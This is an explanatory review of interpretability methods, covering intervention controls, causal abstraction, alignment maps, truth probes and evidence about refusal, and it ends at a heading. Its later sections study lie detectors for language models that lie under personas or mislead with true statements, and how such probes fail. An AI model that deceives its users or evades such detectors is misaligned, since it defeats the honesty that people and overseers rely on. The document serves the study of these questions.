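An edit that leaves the output unchanged is evidence against use only if it would have changed the output of a network that did use the quantity. To show this, researchers need a positive control, which is a case where they know the network uses a quantity and the same kind of edit changes the output. Kantamneni and colleagues had no such control for their 16 failed interventions on the slope, which is one reason those failures are weak evidence that the network doesn't use it.

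Shalev Merin argues that a positive control should match the real test in three respects: how far the edit is from the output, how strong the signal is, and how much of the signal remains after the experimenter removes copies of the inputs. In one control, he swapped in another problem's value when Qwen2.5-7B was about to write a sub-answer, and the model wrote the swapped value in 61% of pairs. This shows that the method can work in an easy case, where the model is about to write the value, but not that it would detect a faint value many tokens earlier.

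He therefore trained five small transformers on a task with a known intermediate result. Each network had to combine two numbers, look up the result in a fixed table, and add a third number that came several tokens later. It never wrote out the intermediate result. Editing this result eight tokens before the answer worked in all five networks, 60 to 98 percentage points more often than editing random directions. The same edit had no such effect in five other networks trained on a similar task that didn't need the result.

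He also found a weakness in one of his tests using the small networks. In the first experiments with direct answers, he had swapped the directions for B after removing those for the copied digit and the answer. This changed the answer in only 1% to 3% of pairs, compared with 28% to 35% without the removal, so most of the larger effect came from the copies and the answer. But the removal left only 35% to 54% of B's directions, and in the small networks this form of the test worked reliably only when at least 55% remained. The low figures were therefore weak evidence that the model didn't use B, so he switched to replacing whole states.

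These negative results differ greatly in what they establish:

| Edit that had little or no effect | Comparison | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Country at the last token, through layer 20 (0%) | Same edit at the city's token: 79% | The network doesn't use the country there |
| All five tokens after B's equation (0.2–0.3%) | Digits in B's equation: 88–90% | The network doesn't carry B forward on its own |
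| B's directions without the copy and the answer (1–3%) | Too little of the signal remained for the test to be reliable | Very little |
| Running total in Ouro, at the end of the sentence that gives the second number (0%) | Whole state there: 0.1%; the second number itself: 91% | The answer doesn't depend on this position, but the total may exist elsewhere |

It is unresolved whether Ouro-1.4B uses the unwritten sum a + b just before it writes the last digit of its answer. Replacing the activity along the sum's directions with that from another problem, in each of the first three loops, changed the digit to the other problem's in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random directions. The effect was not specific to the sum, since replacing the directions for a − b, which these problems don't require, changed the digit slightly more often. In the small networks, an edit of this form still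 worked in 44% to 98% of pairs when the signal was weakened to about the level in Ouro. That suggests the test should have detected the sum if Ouro used it, but a small network trained on one task is an imperfect match for a language model with 1.4 billion weights.

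## Whether the evidence singles out one algorithm

An intervention can show that a network uses a quantity and still leave open which algorithm the network follows, because there is often more than one way to compute the same function. Lepori and colleagues chose such a function to test a method they call circuit probing. They trained a one-layer transformer to compute a² − b² for whole numbers a and b from 0 to 112, keeping only the remainder after division by 113. The network could square both numbers and subtract, or it could multiply a + b by a − b. For a = 12 and b = 5, the two routes are as follows (an arrow means taking the remainder):

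| | Squares | Sum and difference |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediates | 144 → 31 and −25 → 88 | 17 and 7 |
| Answer | 31 + 88 = 119 → 6 | 17 × 7 = 119 → 6 |

Circuit probing searches one part of a network for the weights that compute a proposed intermediate. With the other weights in that part switched off, the selected weights should write similar vectors into the hidden state when the intermediate has the same value and different vectors when its value differs. The search penalizes keeping too many weights. Lepori and colleagues then store one vector for each value and classify new inputs by the closest stored vector. They also switch off only the selected weights and check whether the network still gets the right answers.

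They applied this method and several older ones to the network's attention layer:

| Test | a² | −b² | a + b | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a linear probe | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Accuracy of circuit probing | 99% | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| Network's accuracy without the selected weights | 0.8% | 0.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Interchange-intervention accuracy | 98% | 99% | 1% | 1% |

For a + b and a − b, the search selected no weights at all, so switching off its selection changed nothing.

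All four tests favour the squares, but some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The linear probe could recover a² from a copy of a alone, and replacing that copy would change the output exactly as replacing a² would. The selected weights also made up about 53% of the layer, and removing that many might have disrupted almost any calculation there.

Circuit probing itself gives better evidence. The squares of 2 and 111 both leave a remainder of 4 after division by 113, and every other remainder of a square, except 0, is also shared by two numbers. If the selected weights only passed on the number a, they would produce different vectors for 2 and 111. The classifier stores only one vector for each square, so it would then be right about half the time, but it was right 99% of the time. The search may have created some of this grouping by square, since it selects for it. But Lepori and colleagues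 also trained the network further on two new tasks, and it learned to compute a² faster than an untrained network did, and a + b more slowly. The network therefore probably does compute the squares as an intermediate step.

### Causal abstraction

Circuit probing tests one intermediate at a time. To compare a complete algorithm with a network, researchers use causal abstraction, a relation in which interventions on the algorithm and on the network have matching effects. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with a task from psychology. Somebody sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike in one respect. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does, and no if only one pair matches. If 0 and 1 stand for the objects, an obvious algorithm is:

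- B₁ = 1 if A₁ and A₂ are equal, otherwise 0
- B₂ = 1 if A₃ and A₄ are equal, otherwise 0
- C = 1 (yes) if B₁ and B₂ are equal, otherwise 0 (no)

Geiger and colleagues also describe a small network that carries out this algorithm. Its first hidden layer has four numbers. They are A₁ − A₂, A₂ − A₁, A₃ − A₄ and A₄ − A₃, except that the network replaces any negative number with 0. The first two numbers are therefore both 0 if the first pair matches, and one of them is 1 if it doesn't. The other two do the same for the second pair. If d is the sum of the first two numbers and e is the sum of the other two, the rest of the network computes

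output = |d − e| − 0.99(d + e), or 0 if this is negative

An output of 0 means yes, and a positive output means no.

To check whether the algorithm is a causal abstraction of this network, we need a translation between them. B₁ is 1 if the first two hidden numbers are equal and 0 if they differ, and B₂ depends on the other two in the same way. We can then intervene on the network, let it run, and translate the result into the algorithm's variables, or translate the intervention first and run the algorithm with it. The algorithm is a causal abstraction if both procedures always give the same result.

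For example, take the input (1, 1, 0, 1), in which only the first pair matches. The last two rows of this table show what happens when we replace everything about the first pair with its value on the input (1, 0, 1, 1):

| | First pair | Second pair | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | B₁ = 1 | B₂ = 0 | 0 (no) |
| Network | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 (no) |
| Algorithm after the swap | B₁ = 0 | B₂ = 0 | 1 (yes) |
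| Network after the swap | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 (yes) |

The correct answer for the second input is also no, because only its second pair matches. The swap therefore produces an answer that neither input gives on its own, as the algorithm predicts.

In this translation, each variable must have its own group of hidden numbers, and the groups can't overlap. This requirement is extra because, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, agreement under matching interventions doesn't by itself show where in the network each variable is.

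### A second circuit with different intermediates

Geiger and colleagues then describe another circuit for the same task:

- D₁ = 1 if A₁ and A₂ are equal, otherwise 0
- D₂ = the final answer, computed from all four inputs in a single step
- C = D₂

For the input (1, 1, 0, 1), this gives D₁ = 1, D₂ = 0 and C = 0. The circuit has no variable for the second pair, and D₁ has no effect on the answer, which stays "no" when D₁ is set to 0. In the first circuit, setting B₁ to 0 changes the answer to "yes".

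Even so, we can translate the second circuit into the first. B₁ equals D₁, and B₂ is 1 if D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 if they differ. In the example, D₁ and D₂ differ, so B₂ is 0, which is correct. This works for every input because the answer and the first pair together determine whether the second pair matches.

Interventions on the first circuit can also be translated into interventions on the second, though less simply. Setting B₁ to 0 in the first circuit leaves B₂ unchanged. To get the same effect in the second circuit, we have to set D₁ to 0 and also change the rule for D₂ so that it is 1 when A₃ and A₄ differ. They differ in the example, so D₂ becomes 1, and the answer becomes 1 as it does in the first circuit.

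The second circuit therefore carries out the first algorithm if we allow translations that recombine the variables and rewrite their rules, but not if we can only set individual variables to fixed values.

### How researchers learn and score an alignment map

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the task with two pairs, researchers could not find such groups for B₁ and B₂ until they rotated the hidden state. A rotation is an alignment map, which expresses a hidden state in new coordinates. The map must be invertible, so that one can recover the original state. The researcher assigns some of the new coordinates to each variable of the algorithm and leaves the rest unassigned.

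Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and the map turns them into their sum and their difference. The hypothesis assigns the sum to some variable. An interchange intervention then has four steps:

1. Translate the state for the base input, (3, 1), into (4, 2).
2. Translate the state for the donor input, (5, 2), into (7, 3).
3. Replace the base's first coordinate with the donor's, which gives (7, 2).
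4. Translate this back into the hidden state (4.5, 2.5), and let the network finish its computation.

Nobody knows the right map in advance, so a training procedure called distributed alignment search learns it from examples. Each example consists of a base input, a donor input and the output that the algorithm predicts after the swap. The procedure carries out the swap with its current map, then adjusts the map to make the network more likely to produce the predicted output, leaving the network's weights unchanged. Researchers then measure the interchange-intervention accuracy on held-out examples.

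Whether a score is good depends on the task. If each pair matches half the time, replacing B₁ with its value from another input should change the answer half the time. A swap that did nothing would therefore score 50%.

A more serious problem is that the training examples contain the algorithm's predictions. Training favors any map that makes the network behave like the algorithm, so a high score could reflect what the map has learned rather than what the network does.

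### Why an unrestricted map can match any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that this problem has no limit if the alignment map can be any invertible function. The theorem has five premises:

1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of text and of digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different hidden states at every layer. The paper proves that this is almost certain for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding.
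3. At every layer, and for every possible answer, there is some hidden state that would make the network give that answer. A language model may be unable to produce certain tokens, but this seems to be rare.
4. The network is large enough for the algorithm. It needs enough layers to compute the variables in the right order, and at least one spare number in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

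Under these premises, *any* algorithm that solves the task is a causal abstraction of the network, as long as the interventions use only values from other runs. Every such algorithm has an alignment map with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%.

The proof constructs a map that works like a lookup table. Suppose that some layer of the network that adds three digits has a different hidden state for each of the 1,000 inputs. The map translates the state for (1, 2, 3) into the coordinates (123, 123) and the state for (4, 8, 0) into (480, 480). We assign the first coordinate to the partial sum x + y and leave the second unassigned. The first coordinate determines the partial sum because it identifies the input digits, so 480 gives 4 + 8 = 12.

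Now we run the network on (1, 2, 3) and replace the first coordinate with the one from (4, 8, 0). The result is (480, 123). No input produces this combination, so we can choose which hidden state it maps back to. The algorithm predicts 4 + 8 + 3 = 15, so we choose a state that makes the network output 15. By the third premise such a state exists, and states close enough to it have the same effect. Every new combination can therefore have its own state, which keeps the map invertible.

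We can use the same codes for the rival algorithm that adds y and z first. It predicts 1 + 8 + 0 = 9, so we now translate (480, 123) into a state that makes the same network output 9. The map receives codes for both complete inputs and supplies the answer itself, so its success provides no information about which two digits the network adds first.

Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem to an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost any object carries out almost any computation if any mapping between physical states and computational states is allowed. A common reply was that the object must also have the right causal structure. The theorem shows that this requirement isn't enough if the mapping is unrestricted.

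### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem establishes that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it, so *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* also reports experiments with learned maps.

The first experiments used the two-pair version of the task, in which each object was a list of four numbers. The network had three layers of 16 numbers and solved the task more than 99% of the time. With non-linear maps, interchange-intervention accuracy for the algorithm that compares each pair separately was close to perfect in all three layers. With linear maps, it fell substantially in the third layer, which alone might suggest that the network uses the two comparisons mainly in the earlier layers. The most complex maps reached over 80% even on a network with random weights.

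The other main experiments used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million weights. The models had to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm computes one intermediate, whether the giver is the person named first, and then outputs the other person's name. After a swap that reverses the intermediate, the model should output Kristi.

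Only the two larger models learned this task, but non-linear maps reached 100% on all four models when their weights were still random. The two smaller models matched the algorithm less well after training than before it. The untrained models can't solve the task, so they violate the fifth premise, and the theorem doesn't cover their perfect scores. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that a network can solve the task, let alone that it uses the proposed algorithm.

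The learned maps did not succeed with every algorithm. In the task with two pairs, one candidate algorithm copies the first object and later does all the comparisons in a single step. Accuracy for this algorithm stayed at about 50% with every type of map. The second premise still seemed to hold, since no two of 1.28 million inputs shared a hidden state. When the researchers trained a map on only 1,000 examples, it fitted more than 99% of them, so the map most likely failed on the full set because it was too small to memorize it.

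The distances between hidden states suggest why this algorithm was so difficult to match. The researchers measured the smallest distance between two inputs that agreed on both comparisons, and the smallest distance between two that disagreed on at least one. The second distance was about twice the first in the raw inputs, and about 45 times the first in the third layer. Training had pushed the hidden states of inputs with the same comparison results close together, which made individual objects hard to distinguish. So a non-linear map of limited size could still match the comparisons better than it matched a copy of the first object, although by the theorem an unrestricted map could match either.

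### Allowing only linear maps

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, since the lookup table in the proof is extremely non-linear. This restriction gives a sensible result for the two circuits, because linear maps alone would not find the first algorithm in the second circuit. Finding B₂ there requires checking whether D₁ and D₂ are equal, and no weighted sum of the two does this, just as no weighted sum of ownership and turn gave the colour of an Othello disc.

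Each step of a transformer begins with a linear reading, and there is also some evidence that networks represent their variables linearly. Geiger and colleagues list studies that found linear variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and several other tasks. They know of no pretrained large language model in which researchers have shown that a causal variable is non-linear.

Those studies assumed linearity when they searched, which makes their record less reassuring. Non-linear variables occur in small networks. Geiger and colleagues cite recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences, reading one symbol at a time. These networks stored each symbol as a vector whose direction encoded the symbol and whose length encoded its position.

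*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* takes its name from this choice. The researchers found no principled way to balance the risk that linear maps miss a variable the network uses against the risk that more powerful maps supply one it doesn't use. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance, while the most powerful maps were nearly perfect from the start. This makes the linear maps look more trustworthy, but the researchers say they can't formalize that intuition. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so they too may have learned part of it.

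*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can connect features that are causally unrelated in the network, so that together they imitate the hypothesized variable. This resembles the dormant pathways that can make a swap misleading. More flexible maps increase the risk. In one of the paper's tasks, such a map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper adds that finding an imitation doesn't prove the real variable is absent, since the network may represent it non-linearly.

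Restricting the map is still better than leaving it unrestricted, because it allows the test to fail. But a high score then depends on an assumption about how the network represents its variables, and the score alone can't confirm that assumption.

### Testing the map on new kinds of input

Another remedy is to test the map on inputs that differ from its training examples, since a lookup table is useless for inputs it doesn't contain. In the main experiments with Pythia, the test sentences were new to the map but contained names it had seen in training. The researchers repeated the experiment on the largest model with separate sets of names for training and testing. Even complex maps now failed on the version with random weights. On the trained version, the non-linear map was still perfect, and the linear map still did fairly well.

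The paper's main text mentions only that the map failed on new names. The contrast between the two versions, which appears in an appendix, seems more important. It suggests that a non-linear map can be informative if the test requires it to do more than memorize. However, this is one experiment on one model, and new names are a fairly small change. The experiment also doesn't explain why the maps for random networks worked on new sentences with familiar names.

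Geiger and colleagues base their reply on generalization. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, because such a map would give an experimenter complete control over the network in the algorithm's terms. But they argue that most of these matches explain very little. People usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do in cases they haven't observed, or after it has learned something new.

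Their example is a child who can do the task when one pair consists of shapes and the other of faces. If she compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, as long as she can tell up from down. If she instead uses a lookup table for shapes and faces, there is no basis for predicting how she will do with arrows.

There is some evidence that this works for language models. Geiger and colleagues cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which a model had to decide whether a price lay between two numbers. The researchers located variables with linear maps, and these variables helped predict whether the model would still be right when the prices were in another currency, such as Turkish lira.

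This reply makes the choice of map partly testable. Researchers can learn a map on one kind of input and check whether its swaps still have the predicted effects on another. Predicting the network's ordinary answers to new inputs isn't enough, because rival algorithms, such as the two for a² − b², may agree on all of them. Two algorithms could also both pass the swap test, in which case it would not decide between them.

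### Too little evidence or several pathways

An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence pins it down, up to differences that don't matter for the question. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this in networks so small that they could search through the possible explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three numbers each. It computes "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build this function from simpler ones:

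| | Intermediates | Answer | Values for the input (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route one | "a or b", "a and b" | the first but not the second | 1 and 1, so 0 |
| Route two | "a but not b", "b but not a" | either of them | 0 and 0, so 0 |

Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, parts of the network that give the right answers when everything else is removed. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical operations. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate quantities. They found 159 assignments of these quantities to neurons with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

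Other networks gave similar results. As the hidden layers grew from two to five numbers, the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700, not counting networks in which the search found none. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Méloux and colleagues treat all of these explanations as rivals unless they are trivial variants, but several explanations can fit for at least two reasons. One is that there is too little evidence. Suppose a neuron has the value 0 for the input (0, 0), 1 for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and 2 for (1, 1). The neuron computes "a or b" if we count every value above 0 as "true", and "a and b" if we count only values above 1. Both interpretations fit because the neuron holds the sum a + b, and the study allowed only interpretations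 with two values. Allowing interpretations with more values would remove this ambiguity. Most of the hundreds of interpretations for each circuit are probably of this kind.

The other reason is overdetermination, where the network has several pathways that are each sufficient for the answer. Suppose a network adds three digits, x, y and z, in two separate parts. One part adds x and y first, the other adds y and z first, and the network outputs the average of the two results. This network uses both algorithms, so it would be a mistake to ask which one it really uses.

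Interventions on the whole network can reveal this. For the input (1, 2, 3), both parts give 6. If we replace x + y in the first part with its value for (4, 8, 0), that part gives 15 and the average becomes 10.5. If we instead replace y + z in the second part with its value for (4, 8, 0), that part gives 9 and the average becomes 7.5. Each swap moves the output only halfway to the value we would expect if the network used that part alone. For example, a network that used only the first part would output 15 after the first swap.

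The search for circuits tests each part with the rest of the network removed. It can therefore show that a part is sufficient by itself, but not that the complete network relies on it. Some of the 85 circuits may be separate pathways, but others probably differ only in a connection that has no effect.

The perfect scores for two different algorithms are harder to interpret. Apart from small random variations, the network has only four inputs, which make 16 pairs of a base and a donor, so repeating the same swaps on more examples would add little. One could instead give the hidden numbers values that no input produces, or intervene on both algorithms' variables in the same run to see whether they belong to separate pathways.

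Training a network on more tasks may also reduce the number of valid explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logical functions at once, the number of valid explanations per function fell as the number of functions rose from one to four, then levelled off. This is mildly encouraging for large language models, which have far more inputs and tasks. But larger networks had more valid explanations, and Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should have to show why.

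They also consider whether a unique explanation is necessary. Several explanations may work equally well for someone who only wants to predict or control a network. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem of choosing between them, because rivals may differ by only one neuron, and in their experiments simplicity could not identify a unique explanation.

The number of distinct explanations also depends on the question. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two locations as two incompatible explanations. The location matters to someone who wants to edit the network, but not to someone who only wants to know whether it adds x and y first. For the second person, the 159 assignments matter only because they include more than one algorithm.

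## What a probed quantity may be called

Researchers can show that a network holds a quantity, that it uses the quantity, and even which algorithm it follows, and still give the quantity the wrong name. Calling a state "the two faces have the same expression" implies that the state is about the faces, and that it is wrong if they differ. Philosophers call this relation representation. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three criteria for it that are common in the philosophy of cognitive science:

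1. *Information.* The state carries information about the property.
2. *Use.* The system uses this information to perform its task.
3. *Misrepresentation.* The state can be wrong about the property.

Geiger and colleagues apply the criteria to a single variable in the task with two pairs of objects. Suppose the second pair consists of faces, and B₂ is 1 if their expressions match and 0 if they differ. B₂ is always correct on ordinary runs, so it carries information about whether the expressions match. The algorithm uses B₂ to compute its answer. B₂ can also be wrong. If an experimenter sets it to 0 when both faces are smiling, it has the value for "different", and the final answer is wrong as a result.

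Harding turns each criterion into a test. The test for information is whether a probe can predict the property on held-out examples. In the test for use, an experimenter changes the hidden state so that every plausible probe becomes less certain about the property, while probes for other properties give about the same results. The output should then get worse in the expected way. For example, after "the man with the children", a model might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the edit erased only the information about whether the subject is singular, each should end up at about 50%. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, the edit has changed something else.

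The test for misrepresentation is to correct the suspected error and check whether the model's output improves. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that its hidden state represents "waltzes" as a verb. She edits the hidden state until probes classify the word as a noun. If she is right, BERT should now give the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical.

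These tests require the experimenter to leave all other properties unchanged, but she can check only the ones she has thought of. If two properties always occur together, it may be impossible to change one without the other. Harding accepts that there may then be no fact about which one the state represents.

### What counts as an error

A network's arithmetic doesn't determine whether a value is a mistake, so the third criterion needs a standard of error from somewhere else. Suppose a network correctly judges whether two faces have the same expression, except that it treats a smile and a smirk as the same. We could say that it misrepresents this pair. We could also say that its variable stands for "the same expression, or a smile and a smirk", in which case it has made no mistake.

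The second description fits the network better because it predicts even the wrong outputs. But if researchers always chose the best-fitting algorithm, they could redescribe every error, and no state would ever misrepresent anything. Geiger and colleagues therefore suggest that an algorithm that fits imperfectly can sometimes be the better explanation. It may be simpler, and so a better guide to new cases. The system around the network may also correct the wrong answers as errors, which pulls the network towards the simpler algorithm. Harding takes the standard for error from the task, which includes a measure of how good each output is.

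An imperfect fit can also mean that the researcher has the wrong algorithm. Misrepresentation is more plausible if the errors are rare and have consistent effects. For instance, if the network also had to describe the smile and the smirk in words, it should describe them as the same.

Whether a probed value is correct can depend on what the quantity is called. In the earlier example of a noisy point, the network's value of 3.2 is correct if it is called the slope of the line through the observed point, but wrong if it is called the slope of the line that generated the data, which is 3.

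### Truth and its rivals

Researchers would like to use truth probes on statements that they can't check themselves, but they have to train them on statements that they can. Several properties may coincide on those. This table gives an example with a hypothetical model that is bad at multiplication, where "believed" means only that the model would give the statement as its answer if it had no reason to lie:

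| Statement | True | Commonly asserted | Believed by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | yes | yes | yes |
| Rome is the name of a country. | no | no | no |
| Humans have exactly five senses. | no | yes | no |
| 4,817 × 3,962 = 19,084,954 | yes | no | no |

If the training set contains only statements like the first two, a probe for any of the three properties gets a perfect score. The last two statements distinguish all three properties.

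Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, list other properties a probe might be detecting, including "true and contains no negation", "true or asserted in textbooks" and "believed by person X". They also point out that a probe learns to predict labels. If some labels are wrong, a probe for what people commonly believe may score higher than a probe for the truth. For example, one early dataset includes the claim that humans have five senses.

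That dataset comes from Azaria and Mitchell (2023), who trained small neural networks to classify about 6,000 statements from a language model's hidden states. The networks were trained on five topics, such as animals and companies, and did fairly well when tested on a sixth. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with LLaMA 30B and got accuracies of 69% to 97%, depending on the topic and layer. When they negated the statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy on scientific facts fell from 81–83% to 37–41%, which is worse than guessing. Even with the original facts and some negated statements about companies added to the training set, accuracy reached only 53–60%.

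Burns and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels. They trained a probe on pairs consisting of a statement and its negation. If p and q are the probe's outputs for the two, training minimizes

(1 − p − q)² + (the smaller of p and q)²

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second pushes them away from 0.5. Burns and colleagues often got accuracies above 80%, but only 62% on GPT-J, the only model in their study with the design now standard for language models. Levinstein and Herrmann got 50% to 57% with the same method on LLaMA 30B. At the last layer, their probe gave an average probability of 0.97 to statements without a negation and about 0.03 to those with one. These two values give a loss of only 0.0009, so the probe had almost minimized the loss by detecting the word "not".

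Levinstein and Herrmann argue that no such formula can single out truth, because other properties are just as coherent. If 80% of people believe a statement and 20% believe its negation, these shares also add up to 1. Their argument seems right for "believed by most people" but is weaker for "true and commonly believed". Neither a little-known truth nor its negation has that second property, so both outputs would be 0 and the formula would penalize the probe. To avoid this, the probe would have to treat negated sentences differently, which their experiment shows a probe can do.

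They also doubt that an accurate probe would reveal what the model believes. In their analogy, a forecaster has an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. She makes excellent forecasts by reversing his tips. Her forecasts are based entirely on his advice, but they aren't his beliefs, because he buys stocks according to the original tips. A probe could likewise extract the truth from states that the model uses in another way, so calling the probe's output the model's belief requires evidence that the model uses those states in the same way.

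### How far truth probes transfer

Marks and Tegmark (2023) later had more success, reporting that linear probes trained on one set of statements also worked on others. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested how well a classifier could do from the wording alone, using short runs of letters and words. On statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller, it was right 97% to 99% of the time, so a probe's success there shows very little. But when Garg trained it on those statements and tested it on Spanish–English translations, its accuracy was 49%, compared with 97% for the published probes. The probes must therefore detect something that correct comparisons and correct translations share, which rules out many cruder alternatives to the label "true".

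The evidence for other labels is weaker. Published probes identified a user's age, gender, education and economic status from a model's hidden states with accuracies of 94% to 98%, but a classifier given only the text reached 92% to 98%. The conversations had been written to reveal these attributes, so Garg concludes that the scores can't show whether the model represents them.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, also found limits to how well truth probes transfer. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 means the ranking is exactly reversed. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect from layer 4 onwards, but its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0 in layers 4 to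 10. We would expect this if the early layers encoded whether the city and the country belong together rather than whether the sentence is true. The probe worked on both kinds of statement from the middle layers onwards. Levinstein and Herrmann had probed late layers of their model, so the choice of layer can't fully explain the failures they found.

Counting was a more lasting problem. One task was to judge statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on a two-city version reached only 0.57 on this task, while one trained on the task itself reached 0.82. Probes trained on equations with two operations stayed below 0.65 on equations with three. Poulis and colleagues did not test whether the models could judge these statements when asked. A model that can't work out whether an equation is correct has no belief about it, so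 the arithmetic failures are evidence against calling the probed quantity "true" but not necessarily against calling it "believed by the model".

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the successes and failures. It reports that models have both a general truth direction and domain-specific ones. Interventions along the domain-specific directions worked better, so the direction that best fits the general name "truth" has less influence on the output than the narrower ones.

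### Lies, role-play and misleading truths

A model playing a medieval astronomer may claim that the sun orbits the earth. Whether this is a lie depends on whose beliefs count. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) uses the beliefs of the model's ordinary assistant persona. The researchers asked each question five times under the instruction "You are a helpful assistant" and required consistent answers. They count a reply that contradicts this default belief as a lie, even if the model is only playing a role.

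They collected 8,916 replies from three models, with 15 personas such as flat-earthers and astrologers. Many earlier probes could separate the personas' false replies from the assistant's true ones, but the instructions at the start of each conversation gave the answer away. The researchers therefore placed both replies after the same persona instructions. They also built three tests in which truth conflicts with another property:

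- *Likelihood.* Earlier examples reward false answers, so a false answer becomes more likely.
- *Persona's belief.* The model plays someone who privately believes, say, that 7 × 6 = 13.
- *Compliance.* The model has to answer 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)" and "[11]".

These are the AUROC scores of some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

| Probe's training data | Same persona instructions | Likelihood | Persona's belief | Compliance |
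|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Role-played honesty and deception | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In the last column, the earlier probes mostly rank a wrong answer in the right format above a correct answer in the wrong format. "Follows instructions" would be a better name than "honest" for what they detect in this test.

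The new probe's training data include questions that the model has been told to answer incorrectly, which separates truth from compliance and likelihood, so its perfect scores on the three tests are unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge. Its score of 0.976 on the personas is more impressive, but other confounding properties probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 on the personas.

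The study also can't separate truth from default belief. Von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question that the assistant answered incorrectly, so the two labels agree on all the remaining ones. Discarding them makes sense for a lie detector, but the new probe might fail on a false statement that the model believes.

"Deceptive" is different again, because a true statement can mislead. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, gives the example of a witness who was asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He truthfully replied that his company had once had one in Zurich, but he had also had accounts of his own.

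Berger trained truth probes on three models and tested them on lies, misleading truths and honest answers. With Gemma-2-9B, a probe trained on isolated statements flagged 84% of the lies, 47% of the misleading truths and 18% of the honest answers. When Berger trained and tested the probe on statements that followed a question, the figures were 80%, 64% and 5%.

The second probe is better at catching misleading replies, but it may not be detecting deception. In its training data, a true statement was normally also a correct answer to the question before it, so the probe may have learned to detect correct answers, which misleading truths are not. Berger also wrote the replies and fed them to the models, so the test shows how probes respond to misleading text, not how they respond to a model that is trying to mislead.

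### Three kinds of evidence about refusal

Similar problems arise with names for a model's behaviour. Joshi and colleagues use refusal as an example and separate what three kinds of evidence support:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts from a layer whether the model will refuse. | Refusal is decodable from this layer. | The layer represents or computes refusal. |
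| Overwriting the state changes how often the model refuses. | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions. | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the edit will work on new kinds of attack. |
| The model has complied with one harmful prompt, and a particular edit would have made it refuse. | The edit would have caused refusal in this run. | The same edit would work on other prompts. |

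The probe's evidence is weak because an earlier layer may encode something else, such as whether the request is harmful, that affects both the probed state and the refusal.

Even the other two kinds of evidence don't establish whether the state stands for refusal or for "this request is harmful", because increasing it should make the model refuse either way. To tell which it is, researchers need cases where harm and refusal don't occur together, such as a harmless request that the model refuses because its instructions forbid the subject. The state should be high if it stands for refusal and low if it stands for harm.

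Joshi and colleagues illustrate the general point with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetized. They look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, if the sentiment of a text always changes with its topic, no analysis of those texts can show which of the two a state represents.

### Choosing a variable and fixing its labels

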